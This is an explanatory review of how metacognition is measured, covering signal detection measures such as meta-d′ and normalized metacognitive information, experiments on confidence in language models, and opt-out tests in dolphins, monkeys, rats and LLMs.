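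The type 2 receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of calibration. The researcher picks a confidence threshold and computes the share of right answers above it (the type 2 hit rate) and the share of wrong answers above it (the type 2 false-alarm rate). Moving the threshold traces a curve, with hits on the vertical axis and false alarms on the horizontal one. The area under this curve is the AUROC used in the earlier comparisons. For Model A, any threshold lets through all the answers or none, so the curve is the diagonal and the area is 0.5. For Model B, a threshold between 99% and 100% lets through every right answer and no wrong one, so the area is 1. The area depends only on the order of the ratings, so B's would be the same if it stated 60% and 10% instead of 100% and 99%.

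### Why an easier task raises the area

Someone who guesses at random between two options can't tell which answers are right, because the right ones are right only by chance. Fleming and Lau use this example to show that task performance limits metacognitive sensitivity. The limit rises gradually as performance improves.

The earlier observer judges whether dots move left or right from one noisy sample, and its confidence grows with the sample's distance from zero. When the task is hard, samples on right and wrong trials fall at similar distances from zero, so confidence barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. When the task is easy, right answers come mostly from distant samples, while errors occur only when noise carries the sample across zero, usually not far. If the average samples for the two directions are 1, 2 or 3 standard deviations apart, the observer gets 69%, 84% or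 93% of trials right, and the best possible type 2 areas are about 0.66, 0.80 and 0.90.

Two models with areas of 0.66 and 0.80 may therefore be using their evidence equally well. To find out, researchers need to measure the evidence and the confidence on the same scale.

### From d′ to meta-d′

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, supplies that scale. A task has two kinds of item, S1 and S2, and the observer answers "S1" or "S2". A hit is an "S2" answer to an S2 item, and a false alarm is an "S2" answer to an S1 item. The theory assumes that each kind of item produces normally distributed evidence with the same variance, and that the observer answers "S2" when the evidence exceeds a criterion. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is then

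$$d'=z(\text{hit rate})-z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal distribution. With a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16, $z$ is about 1 and −1, and d′ is about 2. The position of the criterion is

$$c=-\tfrac12\,[z(\text{hit rate})+z(\text{false-alarm rate})]$$

which is 0 here. An observer with the same evidence but a readiness to answer "S2" might have 0.93 hits and 0.31 false alarms. Accuracy drops from 84% to 81%, but d′ is still about 2, and the change appears in $c$, which becomes −0.5.

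Fleming and Lau advise against putting type 2 hits and false alarms into the same formula, because it assumes two normal distributions with equal variance. Even when the evidence for S1 and S2 meets that assumption, the evidence on correct and incorrect trials does not.

Meta-d′ avoids the problem by working backwards from the ratings. It is the d′ that an ideal observer, one whose confidence uses all the evidence behind the answer, would need in order to produce the observed ratings. Suppose a model with a d′ of 2 gives ratings with a type 2 area of about 0.69. An ideal observer with that d′ would reach 0.80, and would need a d′ of only 1.2 to reach 0.69. The model's meta-d′ is then 1.2, and its metacognitive efficiency is

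$$\frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}=\frac{1.2}{2}=0.6$$

Researchers fit meta-d′ to the full distribution of confidence ratings, not just to the area under the type 2 ROC curve. They usually interpret a meta-d′/d′ ratio of 0.6 to mean that 40% of the evidence behind the answers was not reflected in the ratings.

The ideal observer in this definition is first-order, because a single sample determines both its answer and its confidence. The first-order account therefore predicts a ratio of 1 for a system working perfectly, and a high ratio is not evidence of a second process.

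### Three models on three two-choice tasks

Servajean and Servajean measured meta-d′ in GPT-5 at its default reasoning effort, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with reasoning switched off, and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a piece of text was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence. They answered each item in a new conversation and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The sentiment task had 20,000 items, and the other two had 10,000 each. Servajean and Servajean estimated meta-d′ with *HMeta-d* (Fleming, 2017), a Bayesian method that returns a range of plausible values.

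| Model | Task | d′ | meta-d′/d′ | Type 2 area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Sentiment | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.874 |
| GPT-5 | Speech or writing | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.726 |
| GPT-5 | Missing "the" | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.772 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Sentiment | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.805 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Speech or writing | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.629 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Missing "the" | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.565 |
| Mistral-Medium-2508 | Sentiment | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.852 |
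| Mistral-Medium-2508 | Speech or writing | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.668 |
| Mistral-Medium-2508 | Missing "the" | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.546 |

All nine ratios were reliably below 1. When Servajean and Servajean compared different models on the same task, the area and the ratio mostly agreed, but the area was misleading when they compared one model across tasks. DeepSeek's area fell from 0.805 on sentiment to 0.565 on the missing "the", which suggests much worse self-assessment, but its ratio did not change significantly. Across the nine combinations of model and task, the rank correlation between the area and d′ was 0.9.

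In one comparison, the two measures gave opposite rankings. DeepSeek on the sentiment task had a larger area than Mistral on the speech-or-writing task (0.805 against 0.668) but a smaller ratio (0.69 against 0.77), and both differences were statistically significant. Servajean and Servajean chose this pair, which differs in both model and task, to show that such a reversal can happen.

Task performance is probably not the only reason the areas varied so much. Outside the sentiment task, the models left parts of the five-point scale unused, and Mistral used essentially two points. Answers with the same rating count as ties, which pull the area towards 0.5. GPT-5's area on speech or writing was 0.726, although its meta-d′ was 2.0 and an ideal observer with a d′ of 2.0 and finely graded ratings would have an area of 0.80. Unlike the area, the meta-d′ fit accounts for the coarseness of the scale.

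On the sentiment task, the answers that Mistral and DeepSeek rated lowest were right less than half the time, which could also be mistaken for error detection. These answers made up only 1.91% and 0.76% of the items, respectively, and Servajean and Servajean point out that the placement of the criteria can produce this pattern. For instance, if a model answers "positive" only when the evidence is strong, it will answer "negative" to some items whose evidence leans slightly towards positive, and most of those answers will be wrong.

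### Moving the criterion under risk

In a separate experiment, Servajean and Servajean tested whether models adjust their decisions when one kind of mistake has serious consequences. They gave the models the same tasks without asking for confidence. In the prompt, they described either "S1" or "S2" as a high-risk answer, or didn't mention risk. A cautious model should require more evidence before giving the risky answer, which would shift $c$.

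GPT-5's criterion shifted in the appropriate direction in every comparison. On the speech-or-writing task, $c$ was −0.13 without a warning, −1.21 when "S1" was risky and 1.00 when "S2" was risky. At a d′ of 2.3, the first two values imply that the warning reduced the share of S1 sentences GPT-5 correctly identified from about 85% to 48%, while the share of S2 sentences it mistook for S1 fell from about 10% to 1%. The other two models usually shifted in the right direction too, but less, and each had one comparison with no significant shift. On the sentiment task, DeepSeek's criterion was 0.14 under one warning and only 0.31 under the other.

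GPT-5 did not comply with the warning on speech or writing simply by giving the risky answer less often at random. That would have lowered its d′ from 2.3 to about 1.5, but d′ did not change by a meaningful amount. Across the three models, it did so in only 4 of 27 comparisons between prompts. The switched answers must therefore have been mainly those with weak evidence behind them. This is a form of control, but it does not require the model to represent its own confidence, because an observer with a single sample and a movable criterion would do the same.

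### Open-ended questions

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* explains why meta-d′ does not fit most questions people ask a chatbot, which do not have two possible answers. A model asked for David Soul's home town is not deciding between S1 and S2, so there are no hits and false alarms to compute d′ from. A researcher can avoid this problem by treating "correct" and "incorrect" as the two kinds of item and confidence as the response. But then d′ and meta-d′ come from the same table of confidence against correctness, so their ratio has to be close to 1 whatever the model does.

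Cacioli did this in an earlier version of his paper. He now reports that the ratios gave almost the same ranking of the models as a statistic that describes whether confidence varies more among right answers or wrong ones. A similar objection could be raised against the ratio Dai and Wang used to support a 0–20 scale.

As a replacement, Cacioli uses normalized metacognitive information, a measure that he adapts from work by Peter Dayan:

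$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

The denominator is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right, before anyone looks at the confidence. If a proportion $p$ of the answers are right, it is

$$H=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The numerator is how much knowing the confidence reduces this uncertainty on average. Models A and B both start with 0.72 bits of uncertainty. Model A's constant 80% rating removes none of it and scores 0, while Model B's ratings remove all of it and score 1. The measure doesn't assume normal distributions and works for any task whose answers can be marked right or wrong. In a finite sample, even random ratings seem to carry a little information, so Cacioli shuffles the ratings 2,000 times and subtracts the average result.

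Dividing by $H$ corrects for how often the model is right, but unlike dividing by d′, it does not give an ideal observer the same score at every level of task sensitivity. An ideal observer with a d′ of 1, 2 or 3 would score about 0.06, 0.19 and 0.32, even though it always uses all of its evidence. The measure is therefore closer to metacognitive sensitivity than to metacognitive efficiency, although Cacioli calls it the latter. In his data, it ranked the models in the same order as the type 2 area did.

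It also gives credit for confidence based on surface cues, so the imaginary model that gave 80% for every easy question and 20% for every hard one would score 0.28.

### A grader biased against long answers

Cacioli tested Llama 3 8B, before and after post-training, along with Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Each model answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions at seven temperatures. Confidence was the length-normalized token probability of the answer. The main result in the paper's second version was that the models' ranking by accuracy, with Gemma first and Mistral last, was exactly reversed when they were ranked by how informative their confidence was.

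The result depended on an automatic grader, which accepted an answer if it matched or closely resembled an entry on the list of accepted answers. "Chicago" would pass, but "David Soul comes from Chicago" could fail because most of the text differs from the entry. Cacioli compared the grader with 1,200 human judgements and found that it had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, because some models wrote much longer answers.

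In the third version, dated July 2026, the grader also accepts an answer that contains all the words of an accepted entry consecutively and in order. Its agreement with the human judgements rose from 0.76 to 0.86. Mistral's accuracy on TriviaQA rose by 13.3 percentage points and Gemma's by only 2.7. Mistral's normalized information fell from 0.328 to 0.206, which moved it from first place to third. The rank correlation between accuracy and information changed from −1.00 to −0.80 on TriviaQA, and on Natural Questions it was zero. With four models, a rank correlation of at least 0.80, positive or negative, would occur by chance a third of the time, so Cacioli no longer claims an inverse relationship between accuracy and information.

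Grading errors can inflate as well as weaken the apparent link between confidence and correctness. If long answers tend to have low token probabilities and the grader tends to mark them wrong, confidence will seem to predict mistakes when it only predicts length. This may have happened with Mistral, though Cacioli does not test it. The new grader does not fully solve the problem, since 18.4% of the answers it rejected in a further check were correct, and this rate still differed between models.

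Some findings held after the correction. Confidence was least informative on science and technology questions in all four models. Raising the temperature lowered accuracy but, in three of the models, hardly changed how informative their confidence was. Keeping only the more confident half of the answers raised accuracy from 47.8% to 74.0% in Llama 3 before post-training, and from 62.7% to 80.1% in Gemma. Models with more informative confidence gained more, as one would expect almost by definition.

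The survey by Liu and colleagues still relies on the earlier ratios, for instance in suggesting that post-training may reduce metacognitive efficiency on scientific questions. In the corrected figures, Llama 3's normalized information on science also falls, from 0.256 before post-training to 0.140 after it. But this comparison covers only one pair of models and uses a different measure from the one the survey discusses.

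### What a meta-d′ ratio leaves open

Even for two-choice tasks, the ratio is only approximately independent of performance. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures on data from people making perceptual judgements. Going from the hardest to the easiest condition raised the type 2 area by 2.29 standard deviations on average, while the ratio fell by 0.18. When Rahnev recoded the ratings to make people look more confident, the ratio rose by 0.27 standard deviations. *Measuring metacognitive performance* (Guggenmos, 2021) also found that the ratio still depends somewhat on performance. These effects on the ratio are modest, and Rahnev still recommends it as a default. However, both studies are about people, and the effects may be a different size in language models.

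The ratio also becomes unstable when d′ is close to zero, because it divides by d′. Rahnev advises using tasks with a d′ above 1. Mistral's d′ on the missing "the" task was only just above 1, and even with 10,000 items the plausible range for its ratio ran from 0.58 to 0.81. Small samples are a more serious problem in some other work. Rahnev recommends at least 100 trials per person, but Liu and colleagues note that studies in which models showed better metacognitive sensitivity than people tended to use fewer than 50 examples.

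A ratio below 1 may mean that evidence was lost before the observer gave a confidence rating. As Fleming and Lau explain, the ratio also falls if the observer has all the evidence but uses the rating scale inconsistently, for example by rating equally strong evidence 4 one time and 3 another. Meta-d′ cannot distinguish these two causes.

Mixing easy and hard items has the opposite effect and raises the ratio. Suppose a two-choice task has equal numbers of easy and hard items, and a model answers 99% of the easy ones and 69% of the hard ones correctly. Its overall accuracy is 84%, and its d′ is about 2. Going only by the wording of the items, the model gives high confidence to every easy one and low confidence to every hard one. It therefore has high confidence in 59% of its right answers and 3% of its wrong ones. An ideal observer with a d′ of 2 and the same 59% would have high confidence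 in 14% of its wrong answers, and would need a d′ of about 3 to reduce that to 3%. The model's ratio is therefore about 1.5, above the supposed ideal of 1, even though it has not monitored its own answers.

The sentiment task given to GPT-5, DeepSeek and Mistral included both whole sentences and fragments, and some items are surely easier to classify than others. If the models lowered their confidence for fragments with no emotional words, this would have raised their ratios. Servajean and Servajean are interested in whether the ratings are useful, so they make no claim about whether the models really monitor themselves. For studies of people, Rahnev recommends tasks with a single difficulty level. A comparable test of a language model would compute the scores separately for each level of difficulty. The model in the example would then have a type 2 area of 0.5 on both the easy and the hard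 items.

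## What have opt-out tests shown about animals?

Animals cannot rate their confidence from 1 to 5, but they can decline to answer. In an opt-out test, an animal learns a task with two answers, such as pressing one lever after a short noise and another after a long one. The experimenter then adds a third response that skips the trial. If the animal skips mainly the trials it would have got wrong, it has some way of identifying them. The procedure needs no language, so researchers have also tried it on AI systems, as in *Using Tools From Animal Psychology to Measure Metacognition in Artificial Intelligence*.

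An animal that declines hard trials could be relying on privileged access or on information that an observer could have too. Hampton (2009), in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, calls the first kind of mechanism private and the second public. For example, you use a private mechanism when you search your memory for the title of B. F. Skinner's first book. You use a public one when you consult a table of hard topics, or judge from your training whether you could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology.

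### When declining pays

Suppose a right answer earns $G$, a wrong answer costs $L$, and declining earns nothing. If the animal has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $pG-(1-p)L$ on average. This is above zero when

$$p>\frac{L}{G+L}$$

With a gain of $G=1$ for a right answer and a loss of $L=3$ for a wrong one, the animal should answer only if its chance of being right is above 75%. At 80% it gains 0.2 per answer on average, and at 60% it loses 0.6. If there is no penalty for wrong answers, the threshold is zero and even a guess is worth making. An animal that never declines may therefore have understood the payoffs.

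Many experiments give the animal a small, certain reward $S$ for declining, which raises the threshold to $(S+L)/(G+L)$. The animal can follow this rule without monitoring itself. It needs some estimate of $p$, which it could get from the tone it has just heard.

### A dolphin, some monkeys and some rats

J. David Smith and colleagues (1995) trained a bottlenose dolphin named Natua to choose a left paddle after a tone of 2100 Hz and a right paddle after any lower tone, down to 1200 Hz. Natua made more mistakes as the lower tones approached 2100 Hz. The experimenters then introduced a third paddle, which replaced the trial with an easy one. Natua rarely used it after very low tones and used it more and more as the tones got close to 2100 Hz. He also wavered between the paddles on hard trials. The longer he wavered, the more likely he was to choose the third one, as Stephen Fleming describes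 in Scientific American's *Can Animals or Computers Have Metacognition?*

Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, moved the choice to a point before the test. A macaque saw a picture, waited, and later had to pick it out from several others. After the wait, but before those pictures appeared, the monkey could take the test or decline it. A right answer earned a peanut, a wrong one earned nothing, and declining earned a less tasty pellet. On a third of the trials, the monkey had to take the test. These forced trials include some that the monkey would have declined, so a monkey that can tell when it has forgotten should do better on the tests it chooses, and Hampton's two monkeys did. They also declined more often after longer waits, and overwhelmingly declined when he showed them no picture at the start. Crystal and Foote (2009), in *Metacognition in animals*, reproduce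 one monkey's data, in which the advantage of chosen tests over forced ones was largest after the longest waits. Shea and Heyes (2009) say more cautiously that the experiment suggests "at least one rhesus macaque" can predict its own success from memory.

In *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys* (Kornell, Son and Terrace, 2006), monkeys bet on their answers after giving them but before learning whether they were right. They saw six pictures in turn and then had to find one of them among nine. A high-risk bet won three tokens if the answer was right and lost three if it was wrong, while a low-risk bet always earned one token. The monkeys could exchange tokens for food. The high-risk bet has the higher expected payoff when $p$, the probability that the answer is right, is above $(1+3)/(3+3)$, or two thirds. The monkeys placed it more often after right answers than after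 wrong ones. They had first learned to bet on perceptual judgements, and this betting pattern carried over to the memory task. In a second experiment, they learned to ask for hints on problems they would otherwise have had to solve by trial and error.

Foote and Crystal (2007) played rats a noise lasting between 2 and 8 seconds. The rats had learned to classify noises of 2 to 3.6 seconds as short and noises of 4.4 to 8 seconds as long, according to Scientific American's *Rat-Think*. After the noise, a rat poked its nose into one hole to take the test or another to decline it. A right answer earned six pellets, a wrong answer earned none, and declining earned three (Crystal, 2019). Three rats declined most often when the noise was near the middle of the range. Their accuracy on these noises also fell further when they had to take the test than when they could decline it.

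Five other rats took the test about 98% of the time. The experimenters concluded that these rats had not learned what the holes were for, but their behaviour may have another explanation. With these rewards the threshold is $3/6$, or 50%, and a rat that presses a lever at random is right half the time. Declining therefore never earned more pellets on average than guessing, and the five rats lost nothing by taking every test. Their behaviour is weak evidence about whether they could monitor their own uncertainty.

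### Species that did not show the effect

The best-known failures were with pigeons. Inman and Shettleworth (1999), Sole and colleagues (2003), and Sutton and Shettleworth (2008) all tested them and did not reliably find the pattern. *Rats did not show evidence of prospective information-seeking* notes that later experiments with other tasks had more success, but it reports another failure, with four rats. Capuchin monkeys, unlike macaques, did not show the effect in tests like the dolphin's.

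In *Uncertainty monitoring and information seeking in non-primate animals*, Qu, Shi and colleagues (2023) combined the results of eleven opt-out studies on pigeons, rats, crows and honeybees. On average, the animals declined the hardest trials about 30 percentage points more often than the easiest ones, but they were only 6 points more accurate on tests they had chosen than on forced ones. This advantage was about 10 points in rats and 2.5 in pigeons, where it was not reliably different from zero. The one study of crows and the one of honeybees were also inconclusive. When the animals had to choose before the test, the advantage was 2.5 points, again not reliably different from zero. It was 8 points in the other designs, but the difference between the designs was not statistically significant.

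Qu and colleagues conclude that these species can monitor their uncertainty. Their figures also fit a weaker conclusion, because an animal can learn to decline hard stimuli without being able to tell which of its own answers will be wrong.

### Learned avoidance of hard stimuli

Natua got fewer fish after tones near 2100 Hz, so he may have learned to press the third paddle whenever he heard one. Hampton points out that difficulty varied with pitch in this experiment, so pitch could serve as a surface cue. The same criticism applies to the rats, since the hard noises were always the ones of medium length.

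Inman and Shettleworth introduced the comparison of chosen and forced trials to test whether an animal declines according to the stimulus alone. If it does, its accuracy on a given stimulus should be the same whether or not it had a choice, because the trials it declines are no harder than the ones it accepts. The comparison works only among trials of the same difficulty. Suppose an animal gets 90% of easy trials and 60% of hard ones right, and declines 10% of the easy trials and 80% of the hard ones based on the stimulus alone. With equal numbers of each, it scores 75% on forced trials and 85% on chosen ones, even though having a choice doesn't change its accuracy on either kind.

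Experimenters can also test transfer by changing the stimuli. For the dolphin, Hampton suggests a new task with 3100 Hz as the high tone and 2200 to 3099 Hz as the low ones. An animal that had learned to avoid particular tones would have to learn the new hard ones by trial and error, while an animal that responded to its own uncertainty should decline them immediately. Macaques pass tests of this kind. Hampton's monkeys saw new pictures every day, and *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness* (Templer and Hampton, 2011) reports success across several generalization tests.

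Another control removes the feedback that could teach an animal which stimuli to avoid. Smith and colleagues (2006) had monkeys judge whether a display of pixels was sparse or dense, with a question mark as the third option. The monkeys received their rewards and 20-second penalties only after every four trials, with all the rewards first, so they could not tell from the order which answer had earned what. One monkey still chose the question mark most often near the middle of the density range.

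### A constant tendency to decline

These controls are effective against an animal that has learned which stimuli to decline. In 2008, Smith and other colleagues published a model of an animal that passes the main tests without having learned this. In the model, past rewards have given the animal a weak tendency to decline that is the same for every stimulus. Its tendency to give one of the two ordinary answers is strong for easy stimuli and fades towards the middle of the range. The strongest tendency determines the response.

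To see how this works, put the boundary between "short" and "long" at zero and the most clear-cut stimuli at $-A$ and $A$. The animal has a noisy impression $x$ of the stimulus. Between those extremes, the stronger of the two answers has strength $e^{-k(A-|x|)}$, where $k$ sets how quickly strength fades, and declining has a constant strength $T$. Declining therefore wins when

$$|x|<A+\frac{\ln T}{k}$$

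With $A=3$, $k=0.5$ and $T=0.37$, the animal declines whenever its impression is within about 1 of the boundary. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1. For a hard stimulus at 0.5, the animal declines 62% of the time, and its accuracy is 69% on forced trials and 82% on trials it chooses to take. For an easy stimulus at 2, it declines 16% of the time, and its accuracy is 98% on forced trials and almost 100% on chosen ones. As we would expect of a metacognitive animal, it declines hard trials more often, and having a choice improves its accuracy more on those trials.

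The advantage appears even within a single stimulus because the animal's impression of it varies from trial to trial. By declining, the animal removes the trials on which its impression fell near the boundary, where errors are most likely. The animal is the first-order observer with one noisy sample, except that it does not answer when the sample falls in a zone around the boundary.

Crystal and Foote accept that the model explains their own rats' behavior, and they extend it to Hampton's monkeys. In their account, a monkey declines the test when its memory trace has faded during the wait and become weaker than a constant tendency to decline. When no picture is shown at the start, the only trace left is from the previous trial, and it has had even longer to fade. Transfer tests do not rule out the model either, because the tendency to decline was never tied to particular stimuli and so remains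 when the stimuli change.

Withholding rewards for declining does not fully remove the tendency to decline. In an experiment by Beran and colleagues (2006), monkeys judged whether a display held more or fewer circles than a certain number. They could decline by choosing a question mark, which brought no food, hint or easy trial, but a wrong answer meant a 20-second wait. When Crystal and Foote simulated these rules, food per minute was highest with an intermediate tendency to decline. Skipping hard trials was therefore still rewarded indirectly, because it saved time.

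Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009), in *Animal Metacognition*, reply that associative mechanisms explain some of the important results poorly. Part of their evidence is that the monkey with delayed feedback was biased towards answering "dense". The point where it was equally likely to answer "sparse" or "dense" therefore lay well below the middle of the range, and its use of the question mark appeared to be shifted even further. A constant tendency to decline does not predict that extra shift. Crystal and Foote concede that their account needs another parameter to fit it, but regard that as a smaller assumption than metacognition. The discrepancy is small and comes from one monkey, so it is weak evidence for either side.

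Much of the disagreement is about what counts as metacognition. Hampton argues that an animal that declines a test because its memory is weak is using a private state, even if it detects only whether a memory is present. He tentatively favoured introspection as the explanation of his 2001 results after excluding the alternatives he considered. Crystal and Foote want evidence of a secondary representation, one that is about the memory, and object that the same fading trace could drive both the memory answer and the decision to decline. The machine that compares its token probability with a threshold would fit Hampton's description better than theirs.

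### Competition and hesitation

When the option to decline is available at the same time as the ordinary answers, an animal may choose it simply because neither answer attracts it strongly. A dolphin that recognises a low tone goes straight to the right paddle, but one with no strong inclination to go left or right has more time to choose the third paddle, which declines the trial.

The same problem affects a test that Call and Carpenter devised in 2001 for children, chimpanzees and orangutans. An experimenter hides food in one of several opaque tubes, sometimes in view of the subject and sometimes not, and the subject can bend down and look through the tubes before choosing. Children, chimpanzees, orangutans and, in a later version, macaques looked more often when they had not seen the food being hidden. Results for capuchins were mixed. This pattern may not show that the animals were checking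 their own knowledge, because an animal that has seen where the food went may reach for it before doing anything else.

The usual control separates the metacognitive response from the ordinary answer in time, so the animal never has to choose between them. Hampton asked for the metacognitive response before the test, and Kornell and colleagues asked for it afterwards. Crystal and Foote reply that a weak memory trace can still be weaker than the tendency to decline when the choice comes before the test, so the control prevents competition between two movements but does not rule out their model.

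Hesitation is a different kind of cue because the animal produces it. Animals tend to respond more slowly when they are wrong, so an animal could learn to decline the test whenever it notices itself hesitating. Offering the choice to decline before the test appears prevents this, because the animal does not yet have any answers to hesitate between. It might still notice that it is inattentive, perhaps from its posture. But that could explain why Hampton's monkeys declined when they had seen no picture only if seeing a picture made them attentive.

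An animal that bets after answering could use its own hesitation as a cue. Kornell and colleagues' monkeys took longer over answers that turned out to be wrong, and also over answers on which they then bet low. The monkeys' transfer of betting from perception to memory does not rule out this explanation, because slow answers are more likely to be wrong in both tasks.

An animal that uses its own hesitation to decide when to opt out may still be showing metacognition. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* cites studies in which such behaviour contributes to people's confidence reports. An observer can see hesitation, but the animal also feels its own movements, so hesitation does not clearly belong to either of Hampton's categories.

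### Carruthers's first-order reading

The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that an animal can use its internal states without representing them. Beliefs and desires vary in strength. Natua might weakly believe that the tone was high, want a fish, and expect the third paddle to lead to one. Together, these states can make the third paddle the most attractive option without Natua thinking about his own mind. In *Comparative Metacognition*, Carruthers and Williams (2019) therefore explain opting out as a response to estimated risk. They explain the search for information, as in the tube test, by a motivation like curiosity, which is directed at the world.

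This reading is hard to exclude. If the tone has a 60% chance of being high, the answer "high" has a 60% chance of being right. Under the payoff rule, an animal that estimates the chance that the tone is high should therefore decline on exactly the same trials as one that estimates the chance that its answer is right.

Memory tests are the main attempt to get round this problem, because nothing on the screen shows how likely the monkey is to succeed when it decides. Carruthers replies that the monkey can try to answer a first-order question from memory, roughly "What was on the screen?", and take the test if an answer comes back. He also thinks that when people say they opted out because they felt uncertain, their choice may not have depended on any representation of their uncertainty.

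Carruthers's account has trouble when two plans are almost equally attractive, because a system that follows the stronger plan should simply act on it. He therefore proposed a gatekeeping mechanism that stops an animal from acting when its plans are too close in strength and makes it look for more information. His critics answer that a mechanism that evaluates the outputs of first-order processing already does what metacognition is supposed to do. Proust (2019) questions the assumption, shared by both sides, that metacognition must involve representing one's own beliefs.

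Researchers who study macaques have mostly become more confident that the animals have some metacognition. Hampton (2019) writes that some of monkeys' metacognition "appears to be based on introspection of private mental states", and the review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* reports strong evidence that macaques accurately monitor some of their memories. That conclusion goes well beyond learned avoidance of hard stimuli, but it does not settle whether the monkeys represent their memories as memories, which Carruthers denies.

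### Rules for designing an opt-out test

An experimenter should withhold trial-by-trial feedback while collecting test data. Animals need feedback to learn the task, so Smith and colleagues gave their monkeys immediate feedback at first, then switched to delayed feedback with a different range of densities. The experimenter should also count time as part of the payoff and choose rewards that make it worthwhile to decline hard trials, given the animal's accuracy on them.

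The animal should choose whether to take the test before the test appears. Delaying the final response isn't enough if the animal can already see the problem. Hampton criticises a study by Suda-King because the test stimuli were visible when the animals made their choice.

Forced trials should occur unpredictably among the choice trials, with the same stimuli, so that the two sets differ only in whether the animal could decline. Researchers then have to compare the two sets separately at each level of difficulty. Crystal and Foote also recommend simulating a low-level model before running the experiment. If the simulated animal produces the predicted result, researchers cannot use the experiment to distinguish it from a metacognitive animal.

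Transfer tests give the strongest evidence in the first few trials, before the animal can learn the new reward rates. The new task should also break the link between the old cues and success. Changing the pictures breaks it for cues in the pictures, but slow responding can still predict errors.

Finally, the experimenter should vary memory while holding the stimulus fixed. Smith and colleagues (1998) did this by showing two monkeys lists of four random polygons and then asking whether a single polygon had been on the list. Monkeys, like people, remember the first and last items of a list better than those in the middle. Any of 101 polygons could appear in any position, so a monkey could not judge from the test polygon's appearance how hard the question was. The monkeys still declined to answer more often when the polygon came from the middle of the list.

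Both monkeys declined most often when the polygon had not been on the list at all. That made sense for one monkey, Abel, who did poorly on those trials, but not for the other, Baker, who usually got them right. Hampton suggests checking whether Baker was slow to answer on these trials. If he was, he may have been declining in response to his own slowness, even where it did not predict a mistake.

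## Do language models pass on the questions they would get wrong?

An experimenter can explain the payoffs of an opt-out test to a language model in a few sentences, without months of training. The model's choices may also be better evidence than its stated confidence, which could be imitated from its training text. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) designed two games that test models through their choices and tried them on 17 models, the newest released in August 2025. In the Delegate Game, a model can pass a question to a teammate. In the Second Chance Game, it has to avoid repeating an earlier answer that it cannot see.

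### The Delegate Game

Ackerman first gives the model a baseline test in which it answers every question itself. He records whether each answer is right and, for models that return them, the token probabilities. This test serves the same purpose as the forced trials in animal experiments. Because the model doesn't remember the test, Ackerman can reuse the same questions in choice trials and check whether the model passes on the ones it got wrong.

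The game prompt starts with a record of 50 other questions from the same set. For each one, the record shows the model's own baseline answer, without saying whether it was correct, and whether the teammate got the question right. Ackerman simulates the teammate and sets its accuracy. The model then gets a new question, which it can answer or delegate to the teammate, and its goal is to maximize the team's correct answers. If the model's chance of being right is $p$ and the teammate's is $t$, the model should answer when $p>t$. It can estimate $t$ from the record. To do better than always answering or always delegating, it also needs information about how $p$ varies from question to question.

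Ackerman used two public question sets: 447 multiple-choice science questions from GPQA and 500 short-answer factual questions from SimpleQA. Because these differ in both subject and format, Ackerman also made a short-answer version of GPQA and a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, for which Claude Opus 4 wrote the wrong options. Average baseline accuracy ranged from 30% to 75% on multiple choice and from 9% to 42% on short answers, so the models were likely to get many of the questions wrong.

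*Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report on the project, compared a model's accuracy on the questions it chose to answer with its accuracy on the full baseline test, much as Hampton compared chosen and forced trials. Eight of 11 models did better on the GPQA questions they chose, but only two did on SimpleQA. This comparison is hard to interpret because a model can lose its advantage by delegating too much or by missing questions in the game that it got right at baseline. The later paper therefore relies on correlations between a model's decisions and its baseline results on the same questions.

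### Controlling for surface cues

A model could delegate sensibly by recognising hard topics, without monitoring its individual answers. The imaginary model described earlier gets 80% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones right. Suppose it chooses by difficulty alone, answering 90% of the easy questions and 10% of the hard ones. If there are equal numbers of each, the correlation between answering a question and having got it right at baseline is 0.48.

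A partial correlation removes the part that a third variable explains. With $x$ for the decision, $y$ for baseline correctness and $z$ for the topic, it is

$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

In the example, the topic correlates at 0.8 with the decision and at 0.6 with correctness. The numerator is $0.48-0.8\times0.6=0$, so the apparent self-knowledge disappears.

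Ackerman controls for the science questions' field and human-rated difficulty, and for the factual questions' topic and answer type. He also controls for the question's length and its share of non-alphabetic characters. For models that return token probabilities, he adds the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would get the question right.

These controls can remove too little or too much. If difficulty depends on how famous a person is and none of the control variables measures fame, a model that reacts to fame will seem to monitor itself. A model might also estimate what other people know partly from how easily it produces an answer, and controlling for that estimate would then remove some real self-monitoring.

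### Weak correlations and misleading cues

After these controls, many models still showed a statistically significant correlation between answering and baseline correctness, but the highest correlation on any of the four sets was 0.3. For a model that gets half the questions right and answers half of them, a correlation of 0.3 would mean answering 65% of the questions it gets right and 35% of those it gets wrong. Few models had a significant result on all four sets. Newer and more capable models generally did better, and neither the type of question nor the answer format made a significant difference.

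Baseline correctness is a demanding standard because a model may have no good internal signal of its errors to use. In Ackerman's data, the AUROC of token probability for baseline correctness was only about 0.5 to 0.75. He therefore also correlated the decisions with the entropy of the baseline answer probabilities,

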